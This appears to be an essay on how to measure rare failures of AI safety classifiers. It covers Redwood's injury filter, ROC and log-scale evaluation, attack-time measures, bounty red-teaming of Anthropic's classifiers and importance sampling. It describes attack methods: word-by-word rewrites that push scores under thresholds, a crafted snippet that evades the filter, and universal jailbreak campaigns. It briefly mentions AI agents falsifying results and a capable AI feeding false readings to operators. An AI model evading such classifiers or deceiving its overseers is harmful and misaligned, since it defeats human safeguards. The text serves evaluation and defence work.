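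Researchers can easily fix part of this by plotting the false negative rate itself on a logarithmic axis, where a drop from 0.08 to 0.008 percent covers the same distance as a drop from 10 to 1 percent. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so a classifier with no misses has to appear as an upper limit, which the rule of three puts at about 0.12 percent for 2,447 injuries. Each point also needs its exact confidence interval. A reader who saw the long error bars of the four classifiers with two or three misses side by side would not try to rank them.

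Researchers have made a similar change in membership inference, the problem of working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for plotting ROC curves on logarithmic scales and reporting the share of training examples caught at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1 percent. At that rate, an attack called LOSS caught none, which is worse than guessing. In membership inference, the important detail is at the left edge of the plot, where false positives are very rare. Redwood's filter rejects a quarter of harmless text, so its important detail is along the top edge, where misses are very rare. Showing that detail requires a logarithmic scale for misses rather than for false positives.

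### Holding the false positive rate fixed

Any classifier catches more harm if it rejects more text, so a fair comparison has to hold something fixed. The threshold is a poor choice because two classifiers with the same threshold can reject different amounts of text. Redwood's baseline and the classifier with paraphrases both used a threshold of 0.00174, but one rejected 25.5 percent of harmless snippets and the other rejected 27.8 percent. The team held output quality fixed instead, but could measure it only to within about 0.7 points.

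Researchers can match classifiers more closely by fixing the false positive rate. For each classifier, they rank the 97,586 harmless snippets by score, set the threshold to reject the top quarter (about 24,400), and count the misses. This requires no new labels, and almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the misses.

Developers of deployed safety classifiers now make similar comparisons at much lower rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then compared how often the classifiers let through attacks from a set of about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers. Several were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal values while it works. The best standalone probe design had an attack success rate of about 1.4 percent.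 If that rate applies to the whole set, the probe missed roughly 100 attacks, enough to show clearly that designs with fewer layers or a simpler training loss did worse.

Classifiers with the same false positive rate on one source of text can have different rates on another. Two of the systems in that paper both refused 0.1 percent of WildChat but refused 0.073 and 0.038 percent of production traffic. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers, although all of them had the same rate on WildChat. A developer who wants to avoid flagging harmless questions from biologists would need to match the classifiers' false positive rates on those questions.

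At such low rates, false positives are rare too. With 10,000 harmless conversations, a threshold set for a 0.1 percent false positive rate depends on the ten with the highest scores, and the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice the target. A shortage of false positives is much easier to fix than a shortage of misses, because developers have plenty of ordinary traffic and nearly all of it is harmless.

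The share caught at a single false positive rate can also be noisy. For that reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, preferred the area under the curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10 percent. This gives the range from 0.1 to 1 percent the same weight as the range from 1 to 10 percent, whereas in the ordinary AUROC everything below 1 percent makes up only a hundredth of the plot's width. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, reports a partial area that covers only low false positive rates, with the full AUROC as a supplementary measure.

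A classifier with a high area under the full ROC curve (AUROC) can still miss most positives at a strict limit on false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8 percent of the agent runs that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it detected only 18.9 percent.

The AUROC also doesn't measure whether an existing threshold still works. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it but can push harmless items over the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold for a false positive rate of 1 percent. They then replaced the language model that the probe was reading with an updated version, leaving the probe and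 threshold unchanged. In the worst of 18 cases, the false positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18.

Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target without new labels. But this works only if the stored prompts are harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced 1 percent of them with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the reset threshold flagged at most 1.7 percent of harmful prompts. The replacements accounted for all the false positives the target allowed, so the threshold rose until nearly every prompt passed.

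### Would a looser task have been easier to measure?

In a 2022 online discussion of Redwood's results, a commenter suggested that future projects choose a task where false positives and misses both matter. Teams would then have to use a looser threshold instead of getting most of their reliability from a very low one. At a looser threshold, errors are common enough to sample and differences between classifiers are easier to measure. The commenter thought this worthwhile even if the task was less like the high-stakes problem that researchers ultimately care about.

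Ziegler, who posted as dmz, agreed that this might have been wise for the injury project, but he said the ROC plot suggested the classifiers did not differ much even at noticeably higher thresholds. For future projects, he was most excited about tackling the problem directly, with techniques that find errors even when they are extremely rare.

The commenter's arithmetic is correct. Redwood's existing test set would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the false negative rate at a threshold where the baseline missed about 47 of the 2,447 injuries, or 1.9 percent. At the strict threshold, the same chance of detecting a halving requires about 1.57 million labels per classifier. Detecting a reduction of one fifth with the existing test set would require a much looser threshold, where the baseline missed around 350 injuries, about one in seven.

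Google DeepMind's work on probes is close to what the commenter had in mind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for misses and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. The probe they selected for further experiments missed 8.6 percent of short attacks and 42 percent of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories.

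This was enough to separate good designs from bad ones. The selected probe had a weighted test error of 2.64 percent, against 6.18 percent for a simple linear probe, and beat the linear probe in every bootstrap comparison. But the best designs remained tied. The selected probe beat a probe found by automated search 51 percent of the time. Which of these two did better also depended on the type of attack, with the discovered probe missing fewer disguised attacks and the selected probe missing fewer attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

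Observing more errors might not break that tie, because some of the uncertainty comes from training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times with different random seeds, and their bootstrap compared the best of those runs. Redwood tested only the best run for each set of training data. Even with unlimited labels, its test would have ranked only the four classifiers it used, and another set of training runs might have given a different order. A project that follows the commenter's advice therefore needs to repeat the training as well as loosen the threshold.

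Ziegler's reply is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the classifiers each made several dozen mistakes at the loosest thresholds plotted, similar curves make a large difference there unlikely, but a difference of 20 percent could easily have gone unnoticed. The curves at a threshold of 0.1 are also limited evidence about a filter that runs at 0.002.

### Why the curves looked alike

At the chosen thresholds, there were too few misses to tell the classifiers apart. If this were the only reason they looked alike, and adversarial training had helped at every threshold, the curves should have separated as the threshold loosened and misses became more common. Nobody observed this, so adversarial training probably gave no large gain at loose thresholds.

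Perhaps adversarial training did not help the classifier on ordinary stories. The attack snippets were very unlike random fan fiction and made up only about 11 percent of the final classifier's training data. If so, the curves should stay together at every threshold, or the final classifier should do slightly worse because it was trained on fewer ordinary snippets. If misses fall with the square root of the amount of ordinary data, which is only a rough assumption, the lost snippets would have caused about 6 percent more misses, a difference far too small to see. The lack of visible harm is therefore reassuring, but it is not evidence that the attack data had a hidden benefit that offset the loss.

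The base model may also have limited the classifiers. All four started from the same small DeBERTa model, and if it cannot recognize an indirect description of a death, a few thousand more examples may not fix that. If so, the classifiers should keep missing the same snippets, and their curves should stay close at loose thresholds too. All four missed the snippet about a past life, which fits this explanation, but that is only one snippet. Ziegler and colleagues thought that the model's limited ability caused many of the failures and that a larger model would do substantially better.

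Work on re-using a model's representations gives some support for this. Anthropic's researchers retrained only the last layer of a large language model to detect dangerous requests, and it did about as well on unfamiliar attacks as a separate, fully trained classifier about a quarter of the large model's size. Its validation loss was worse than that of fully trained classifiers with the same test performance, and the researchers concluded that the larger base model helped it generalise. For the injury classifier, the natural experiment would be to train a much larger model on the same four datasets. If the larger model's curves separated, the original model was probably too small to show the value of the attack data.

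The last possibility is that the classifiers learned to recognise features typical of attack data, as Redwood Research later suspected, and became more likely to flag text with those features without getting better at detecting injuries. On ordinary stories, the four ROC curves would then be similar at every threshold, just as they would be if adversarial training had brought no gain. ROC curves drawn from random stories therefore can't distinguish these two possibilities. Distinguishing them would require new kinds of attacks that lack the familiar features.

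More than one of these explanations is probably true. There is certainly a shortage of misses at the strict end. At the loose end, a weak base model and attack data that had little to do with ordinary stories both seem plausible, and the published curves don't show which is more likely.

### From loose thresholds to strict ones

Even if a study found a clear winner at a loose threshold, that classifier might not win at a strict one. The misses at a threshold of 0.1 consist of injuries that score below 0.002, which the strict filter would also miss, and injuries that score between 0.002 and 0.1, which it would catch. The second group is usually much larger, so it mostly determines which classifier wins at the loose threshold.

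Suppose a baseline has 2 misses in the first group and 100 in the second. One training method halves the second group and leaves the first unchanged. Misses at the loose threshold fall from 102 to 52, which looks like a large improvement, but the strict filter is no safer. Another method removes only the 2 strict misses. Its total at the loose threshold falls from 102 to 100, so a comparison there would make the method look useless.

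Something like the second case may have happened with Redwood Research's own attack data. Redwood reported that at a threshold of 0.5, its classifier accepted more than 99 percent of the rewrites in the validation set, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them as injuries. Adversarial training seems to have achieved almost nothing against this kind of attack at that threshold, but at the strict thresholds the later classifiers caught many rewrites that had fooled the earlier ones. The training had apparently raised the scores of these rewrites above 0.002 but left them well below 0.5.

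A ranking of two classifiers at loose thresholds is more believable if the ratio between their false negative rates stays steady as the threshold tightens, over the whole range where both still make plenty of mistakes. Even then, the rarest misses may have a different cause. The commenter's proposal is a good way to find out with little effort whether a training method does anything at all. But Ziegler was right to want the rare errors for a filter that has to run at a threshold of 0.002. In 2022, his team had no better way to get an unbiased failure rate than random sampling, and thought there probably was none. They were willing to accept some bias in exchange for a more precise estimate.

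## Searching for failures on purpose

Very low failure rates are hard to measure, so Ziegler and colleagues proposed two substitutes: the share of deliberately written attacks that a classifier lets through, and how hard it is to find a new attack that works. Both depend on someone looking for failures, which produces far more of them than random sampling. Redwood found four distinct misses in a random test of 100,033 snippets. When contractors attacked the same four classifiers for two weeks, they produced about 1,330 confirmed misses.

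### How Redwood timed its attackers

The contractors worked much as they had in the last training round. A web page showed them a snippet describing an injury, and they rewrote it with the word-replacement tool until the score fell below the threshold. The starting snippets came from ordinary story prompts that the team had kept for testing. Each classifier used the strict threshold of the finished filter, but the page rescaled the scores so the target always appeared as 0.05. The contractors did not know which classifier they were attacking.

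The team gave each contractor the four classifiers in a random order and switched them to a different classifier each day. A full day gave contractors time to learn one classifier's weaknesses. The experiment ran for 14 days so that every contractor could spend at least three days on each classifier. The team kept the hours spent on each classifier roughly equal, rather than the number of rewrites, because a contractor who was unusually good against one classifier could otherwise have skewed its result.

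Contractors clocked in before starting, and the page clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Two other people then labelled each rewrite, with a third to break ties. This check matters because a contractor in a hurry has an incentive to submit a rewrite even when it is doubtful that anyone in it is injured. The labellers confirmed 84 percent of the 1,584 rewrites. They disagreed on about 10 percent of the adversarial test examples, roughly 26 times as often as on random snippets.

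The time per success is the total time spent attacking a classifier divided by the number of confirmed misses.

| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per success with the tool (95% interval) | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) | 2.0 times |
| Minutes per success without the tool (95% interval) | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) | 2.2 times |

With the tool, each successive classifier took longer to fool. A smaller experiment tested only the first and last classifiers without the tool, so its estimate is less precise, and the true increase in time could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5 times. With the tool, the range is about 1.8 to 2.3 times if the two intervals are treated as independent. The random test could not rule out that the final classifier was 14 times better or worse than the baseline.

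So adversarial training did make the classifier harder to attack in this way, but people disagreed about how much a doubling mattered. When Redwood first announced its results, one commenter had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. A member of the team replied that he had hoped for more too, and that 4,900 rewrites were not many for such a small model to learn from. Even ten further doublings would raise the time from 26 minutes to about 440 hours, or 11 weeks of full-time work for one person, which a determined group could manage.

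### What a time to failure measures

Suppose an attacker tries $r$ variations a minute and a share $q$ of them fool the classifier. The average time per success is then

$$\tau = \frac{1}{rq}.$$

Better training lowers $q$, and a better tool raises $r$, $q$ or both. The result therefore depends on the attackers, their tools and their instructions as well as on the classifier. It is only useful for comparing classifiers if those three stay the same, which is why Redwood was so careful about the assignment.

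Because $q$ is a share of the attacker's attempts, it is also not a failure rate in use. Redwood's attackers could write any continuation they liked, including ones the generator would almost never produce. To calculate a failure rate from the failures they found, the team would also have needed the probability of the generator writing each one.

The two measures can rank classifiers in opposite orders. One classifier might miss every injury to a unicorn and catch everything else, while another misses one injury in 500 at random. If unicorns account for one injury in a million, the first classifier's failure rate on ordinary stories is 2,000 times lower. But an attacker who has noticed the problem with unicorns can fool the first classifier on every attempt, while fooling the second still takes about 500 attempts on average.

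The average also combines the time spent finding a weakness with the time spent exploiting it again. Someone might spend four hours finding a trick and the next four using it every five minutes. That is 49 successes in eight hours, or about one every ten minutes, although the first took four hours and all 49 expose the same weakness. Something like this happened in Redwood's training rounds, where many contractors found simple tactics and applied them repeatedly. Redwood's average of 26 minutes measures neither the time to the first failure, which matters to an attacker who needs only one, nor the number of different weaknesses, which matters to a developer who wants to fix the classifier.

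### Testing each classifier on attacks meant for the others

The experiment produced four sets of rewrites, one aimed at each classifier. Ziegler and colleagues calculated every classifier's false negative rate on every set. A classifier's rate on its own set is 100 percent by definition, because the page accepted only rewrites that fooled that classifier, so only the other twelve results are informative.

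Those results also need careful interpretation, because a classifier can catch many attacks aimed at another classifier without being any better than it. Suppose two classifiers are equally good and differ only in the random seed used in training. An attacker stops as soon as the text's score drops just below the target's threshold, and the other classifier, whose scores differ slightly, will often still reject the text. Each would therefore catch many of the attacks aimed at the other.

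A lopsided grid does suggest progress, and Redwood's was lopsided. The final classifier caught most attacks aimed at the earlier ones, while attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had failed to remove, rather than new ones it had created. This is useful because a developer might reasonably worry that each round of fixes creates new weaknesses.

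Part of the pattern may instead come from ambiguous texts. If the final classifier was hard to fool with clear injuries, its attackers may have turned to doubtful ones that any classifier would accept. The labels could not filter these out, because the test had no "Unsure" option. A set full of such texts would fool all four classifiers without revealing much about any of them.

To assess how serious the failures were, one researcher on the team rated ten rewrites aimed at each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. Scores ran from 1, for no injury, to 10, for a specific injury of the greatest severity, and combined the severity of the injury with how likely the text made it. Failures of the later classifiers seemed somewhat milder. In the baseline's worst failure, a character has lost a hand, while in the final classifier's worst, a woman who has just arrived in the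 afterlife sees her father there, which implies that he died at some point.

Forty snippets rated by one person are not much evidence, though the blinding helps. The ratings also don't show whether the final classifier got better at catching serious injuries or the contractors just found vague ones easier to get past it. Their instructions rewarded a low score, not a gruesome injury, so someone who tried to write a gruesome one might have gotten it past the classifier.

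### The thousandfold saving

In its first announcement, Redwood claimed that finding one failure of the baseline system by random sampling would take about 30,000 labelled snippets and cost around $10,000. It said a contractor with the tool could find one in 13 minutes for about $8, making the search roughly 1,000 times cheaper.

A commenter objected that this comparison was unfair, because contractors without the tool would also find failures far faster than random sampling does. The team agreed and compared contractors with and without the tool. It later said the tool made contractors about twice as fast, which slightly overstates the measured speedups of 1.5 times (20 minutes against 13) and 1.7 times (44 against 26). Before the measurement, a team member had guessed that the speedup was about tenfold.

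Almost all of the saving therefore came from looking for failures on purpose. At the same hourly cost, an attack without the tool would take 20 minutes and cost about $12, which is about 800 times cheaper than sampling. Using the tool makes the attack another 1.5 times cheaper.

But the factor of 800 compares the costs of two different things. For $10,000, random sampling finds about one failure of a kind that occurs in ordinary use and provides an estimate of how often such failures happen. The $12 search finds an example that may never occur in ordinary use, and it doesn't show how often failures happen. The $12 search is clearly the better choice for a developer who wants training data, but its result can't be used to predict how many failures 200 million outputs will contain, at least without further work.

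Redwood Research suspected that the tool would help much more with blatant failures than with the weak ones in the experiment, because a blatant injury needs several passes of word replacement before the classifier accepts it. That is plausible, but the team did not time searches for blatant failures.

### Redwood's second thoughts

In September 2022 Redwood published a reassessment of the project. Redwood regretted the positive tone of its first announcement and said the classifier was not robust to attack. It did not see the project as evidence that adversarial training fails, since mistakes in the training process could explain the weak results.

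Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, attacked the classifier himself. After about 40 minutes with the tool, he had a snippet in which a couple enjoy a peaceful garden until the man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The injury is unambiguous, but the classifier scored the snippet 0.001, below the filter's threshold of 0.0018. The paper's appendix includes a similar snippet, with the same garden and an exploding heart, that took a researcher about an hour to produce.

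Forty minutes is longer than the contractors' average of 26, but the contractors mostly found indirect injuries. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the researchers' different search habits. The 40 minutes is also a single observation. If successes came at a constant average rate, one success after 40 minutes would be compatible with a true average between 11 minutes and 26 hours. The result shows that blatant failures exist and that a skilled person can find one within a working day, but it is a poor estimate of how long finding the next one would take.

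In the discussion that followed, commenter Quintin Pope gave the garden snippet to GPT-3. GPT-3 also missed the injury when asked directly, but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because he had built the attack against Redwood's classifier. He said the relevant test was how easily someone could break the other model with the same tool. Redwood's grid has the same problem, since every classifier looks better on attacks aimed at another.

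Redwood Research said the classifier still accepted over 99 percent of the validation rewrites at a threshold of 0.5 because the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The examples were also part of the problem. In a typical one, a character remarks that a friend made something look easy the day before, and the reader has to infer that this was slitting a throat. Redwood did not blame the contractors, because it had told them to lower the score as much as they could while keeping the text injurious, which led them to write examples that barely met the definition.

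The most serious possible problem with the measurements is that the classifier had learned to recognise the attacks, since text that people have altered word by word tends to read oddly. Redwood suspected that this explained much of the apparent gain. Even a model that had barely learned from the attack data could have learned to do this, since a score only has to rise from 0.001 to 0.002 for the strict filter to reject the text.

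The doubling in attack time doesn't prove that the classifier got better at spotting injuries, because the contractors tested it with the same methods that had produced its training data. Even the attacks made without the tool resembled the first training round. Attackers can adapt by avoiding the telltale signs of those methods, but this takes time, so the time per success would rise even without such an improvement. A fairer test would have kept one style of attack out of training and measured how long attackers using it took to find a failure.

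### Changing the attacks, or the task

Redwood Research proposed three changes. The first was to reward contractors for finding the most blatant failures they could, and to build tools to help them, because training is unlikely to remove failures that are missing from the training data.

The second was to retrain much more often. Redwood had updated its model only once while collecting rewrites, so a tactic that worked once usually kept working. With many small batches, the classifier would learn each tactic soon after it appeared, and contractors would have to find new ones. Redwood hoped that any attack with recognisable signs would eventually fail. Contractors would then have to write text that looked like an ordinary story, and the classifier could catch it only by detecting the injury. Frequent retraining would also make time to failure more informative, because contractors could no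 longer lower the average by repeating an old tactic.

The third proposal was to choose a task in which causing a catastrophe takes skill. Redwood's classifier could fail by accident, because however well its training had gone, it would let a sentence through if it did not recognise that the sentence implied a death. A bigger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that would teach researchers little about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. Redwood worried most about disasters that only a very capable system could cause, such as by hacking the data centre it runs in and feeding false readings to the operators, and a system that capable should also be able to avoid causing them.

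Redwood suggested imitating this with stories by counting only vividly described injuries as failures and testing a generator trained to avoid them, with no classifier. A very weak generator would almost never describe an injury vividly, so any model that failed would have to know something about how such descriptions work, and should therefore be able to learn to avoid them.

This would be a better experiment for studying whether training can change what a capable model does, but it would be less like the filters that companies now use, where misunderstanding is one of the main dangers. Passing instructions for a weapon causes the same harm whether or not the filter understood them.

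Redwood did not make the changes on the injury task. When a reader asked why, Ziegler said that making them would have meant starting almost from scratch and that the team expected to learn faster from simpler tasks. The team chose tasks where a program could check for failures automatically, which removed the need for contractors and their disputed labels.

Automating the attacker had already proved difficult. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to write snippets on which two slightly different classifiers disagreed, hoping that one of them would be missing an injury. Often the classifiers disagreed because the other one had raised a false alarm, and the snippets were too similar to one another. Difficulty was also likely in principle, because if an attacking model can recognize that a text describes an injury, a classifier built from the same model should be able to learn to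 recognize it too.

### Paying people to break deployed classifiers

AI companies now run much larger searches of this kind, usually called red-teaming. The goal is normally to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in some field. Somebody trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps, so one harmful answer may be of little use to them.

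*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first big test of Anthropic's filters. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that extracted answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417). The researchers calculated the hours from usage logs and adjusted them to match what participants reported, which may have inflated the estimate.

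None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but when the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had more than five. The prototype's resistance came with false positives, as it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

The rule of three assumes that every hour of searching has the same chance of success, which is not true here because attackers learn as they go. Under that assumption, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours would imply, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of fewer than one per 1,570 hours.

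In February 2025, Anthropic invited anybody to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got it to answer all eight. Then four people did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the effort had been even and the chance of success constant, all four successes would fall in the last two of the seven days only about 0.7 percent of the time. Effort was probably not even, since Anthropic announced a cash prize on the third day. Still, someone who had stopped the test after five days would have reported thousands of hours without a success and drawn the wrong conclusion.

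The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although an operator could normally update them in response to an attack.

### Serious vulnerabilities per million queries

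For later systems, Cunningham and colleagues report a discovery rate, which is the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" found divided by the number of queries red-teamers sent. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it elicits answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The intervals below are exact Poisson intervals, which treat the discoveries as independent.

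| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Production system, with a probe as first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but red-teamers found only one in it. If it were as easy to break as the previous generation, and red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities across the two systems, they would find one or none in the production system about 15 percent of the time. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group are better. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less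 than half the previous generation's rate. If the rates were actually equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer designs would occur about 4.5 percent of the time.

Anthropic ran its campaigns at different times and under different rules, and unlike Redwood, it did not randomly assign the same attackers to all the systems. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Each of these changes could affect the number of successes. Anthropic also stopped deducting queries from participants' credits. When queries don't use up credits, participants may send more of them per idea, which would lower the discovery rate without making the system any safer.

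The single vulnerability in the production system shows how much the choice of unit matters. It can be reported as 5 per million queries, as one in an estimated 1,736 hours of work by everyone involved, or as 30 hours of work by the person who found it. The first figure makes the system look nearly perfect, but the last, about a week's work, is probably the most relevant to a company worried about one capable attacker.

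Replaying old attacks on a new system removes the need for another campaign but has the same problem as Redwood's grid. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the queries from their first campaign and found that 14 percent succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training and 0.5 percent against the same model with its classifiers. With an improved set of classifiers, the model refused far less ordinary traffic and even fewer attacks succeeded. The researchers warned that this lower success rate may not be representative, because nobody had been attacking the improved version.

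### Different attackers, different answers

The system with two classifiers in sequence passed or failed depending on who attacked it. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it. Experts outside the programme did, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has seen rapid progress in defenses, but it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, and more than seven hours in the second. The institute calls this a fortyfold increase, but the expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and the seven hours inventing a new attack. Part of the increase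 may be because there was no ready-made attack on the second model.

Time to failure also depends on the topic. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single figure for the whole system would hide that difference, and the five hours would not slow an attacker interested in the less protected topics.

Developers and their critics may also disagree about what counts as a failure. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic still maintained in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. It classed the bypass that had prompted US government action as potentially "narrow" and non-universal. This kept the count of universal jailbreaks at zero, although a broader definition would have included the bypass, which was serious enough to take two models off the market.

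Time to failure may also be becoming a worse measure of human effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, a developer comparing two filters has to give it the same number of queries and the same computing time against each, much as Redwood gave its contractors the same number of hours.

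## Sampling where failures are common and reweighting

Contractors who attack a classifier find failures quickly, but their successes don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely a contractor was to write each sentence. Researchers can avoid this problem by sampling examples with known probabilities. They can then sample mostly where failures are common and reweight the results to correct for it.

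### Labelling the most suspicious outputs

Suppose a filter has accepted 700,000 outputs and 21 of them are misses, a failure rate of 3 in 100,000. The developers don't know this, and they can label at most 14,000 outputs. They use a second detector, perhaps a larger model that is too slow for live traffic, to rank all the outputs from most to least suspicious. The top 7,000 contain 18 of the 21 misses.

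People label those 7,000 and find all 18. Finding as many by random labelling would have taken about 600,000 labels, so this is a very efficient way to collect training data. Ziegler told Filan that Redwood tried something similar, having people label examples on which several classifiers disagreed. This made each label more useful, but the gain was too small to be worth including in the paper.

The developers spend their other 7,000 labels on a random sample of the remaining 693,000 outputs. Only three of those outputs are misses, so the sample has a 97 percent chance of containing none. If the developers find no misses in the sample, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three, that the miss rate among the remaining outputs is below 3 in 7,000. That is about 297 misses, and adding the 18 known ones gives an upper bound of about 315.

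If the developers had labelled 14,000 random outputs instead, they would probably have found no misses. Their upper bound would then have been 3 in 14,000, or about 150 misses in the pool, which is half the bound from the plan that found 18 failures.

To find failures, the developers should label the outputs most likely to be failures, but to bound the number of failures, they also need evidence about the outputs that nobody has read. The 99 percent of the pool outside the suspicious group could contain hundreds of misses of a kind that the second detector doesn't recognise. The developers can rule this out only by labelling a random sample from that part of the pool, and the selective plan labels half as many outputs there.

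With a larger budget, the second detector also lowers the bound. If the developers label the 7,000 suspicious outputs and 93,000 of the rest, and the 93,000 contain no misses, the bound is about 40. A random sample of 100,000 would typically contain three misses and give a bound of about 54.

The original 14,000 labels also give an estimate of the total. Each random label outside the suspicious group stands for 99 outputs, so the estimate is 18 plus 99 for every miss in the random sample. It is 18 about 97 percent of the time and 117 nearly all the rest. The estimate is unbiased because it averages 21, the true total, over many repetitions, but a single estimate is usually too low.

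### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling applies this weighting to newly generated outputs instead of a fixed pool. Researchers draw the outputs from a *proposal distribution* in which failures are more common, then weight each one to correct for how often the proposal produces it.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the real system produces output $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the proposal does. Let $C(x) = 1$ if $x$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure rate $\mu$ unchanged:

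$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,C(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x).$$

The last sum is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal. Researchers can therefore draw $N$ outputs from it, judge each one, and calculate

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,C(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If the proposal produces some failure 1,000 times as often as the real system does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the real system can.

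Redwood's correction for prompts that are hard to answer uses this method, with the unfiltered generator as the proposal distribution. But misses are no more common in unfiltered text, so the correction didn't make them easier to find.

How much a proposal helps depends on the variance of the estimate, which is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2\,C(x)}{q(x)} - \mu^2\right].$$

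Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, rewrite this in a more useful form:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the proposal distorts the mix of failures. It is zero if the proposal makes every failure more common by the same factor, and it grows quickly if that factor varies widely between failures.

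The ideal proposal produces only failures and keeps them in their real proportions, so $q(x) = p(x)C(x)/\mu$. Every draw then has weight $\mu$, so a single draw gives $\mu$ exactly. Nobody can use this proposal, since building it requires knowing $\mu$, but a practical proposal should approximate it as closely as possible.

Suppose the true failure rate is 3 in 100,000 and 10 percent of the proposal's outputs are failures, in their real proportions. Among 2,000 draws there will be about 200 failures, each with a weight of 3 in 10,000. The relative error is

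$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{rN}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9}{200}} \approx 6.7\%.$$

Naive sampling would need about 7.4 million outputs to be as precise. At Redwood's 33 cents a label, that is $2.4 million against $660.

The saving shrinks if the proposal's mix of failures differs from the real one. Suppose half of the real failures are explicit injuries and half are implied, but 90 percent of the proposal's failures are explicit. The relative error then rises from 7 to 12 percent. If 99 percent are explicit, it rises to 35 percent.

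### Half the failures, half the answer

Now suppose the proposal never produces an implied injury. Ten percent of its outputs are still failures, all of them explicit. The 2,000 draws again contain about 200 failures, but each now has a weight of 1.5 in 10,000. The estimate is 1.5 in 100,000, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.3 to 1.7. In relative terms this interval is as narrow as the one from the good proposal, but the true rate of 3 in 100,000 is far outside it.

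The data contain no sign of the error. The researchers have 200 failures with equal weights and a precise estimate, but it is half the true value. When naive sampling finds few failures, by contrast, the wide interval makes it clear that the test was too small.

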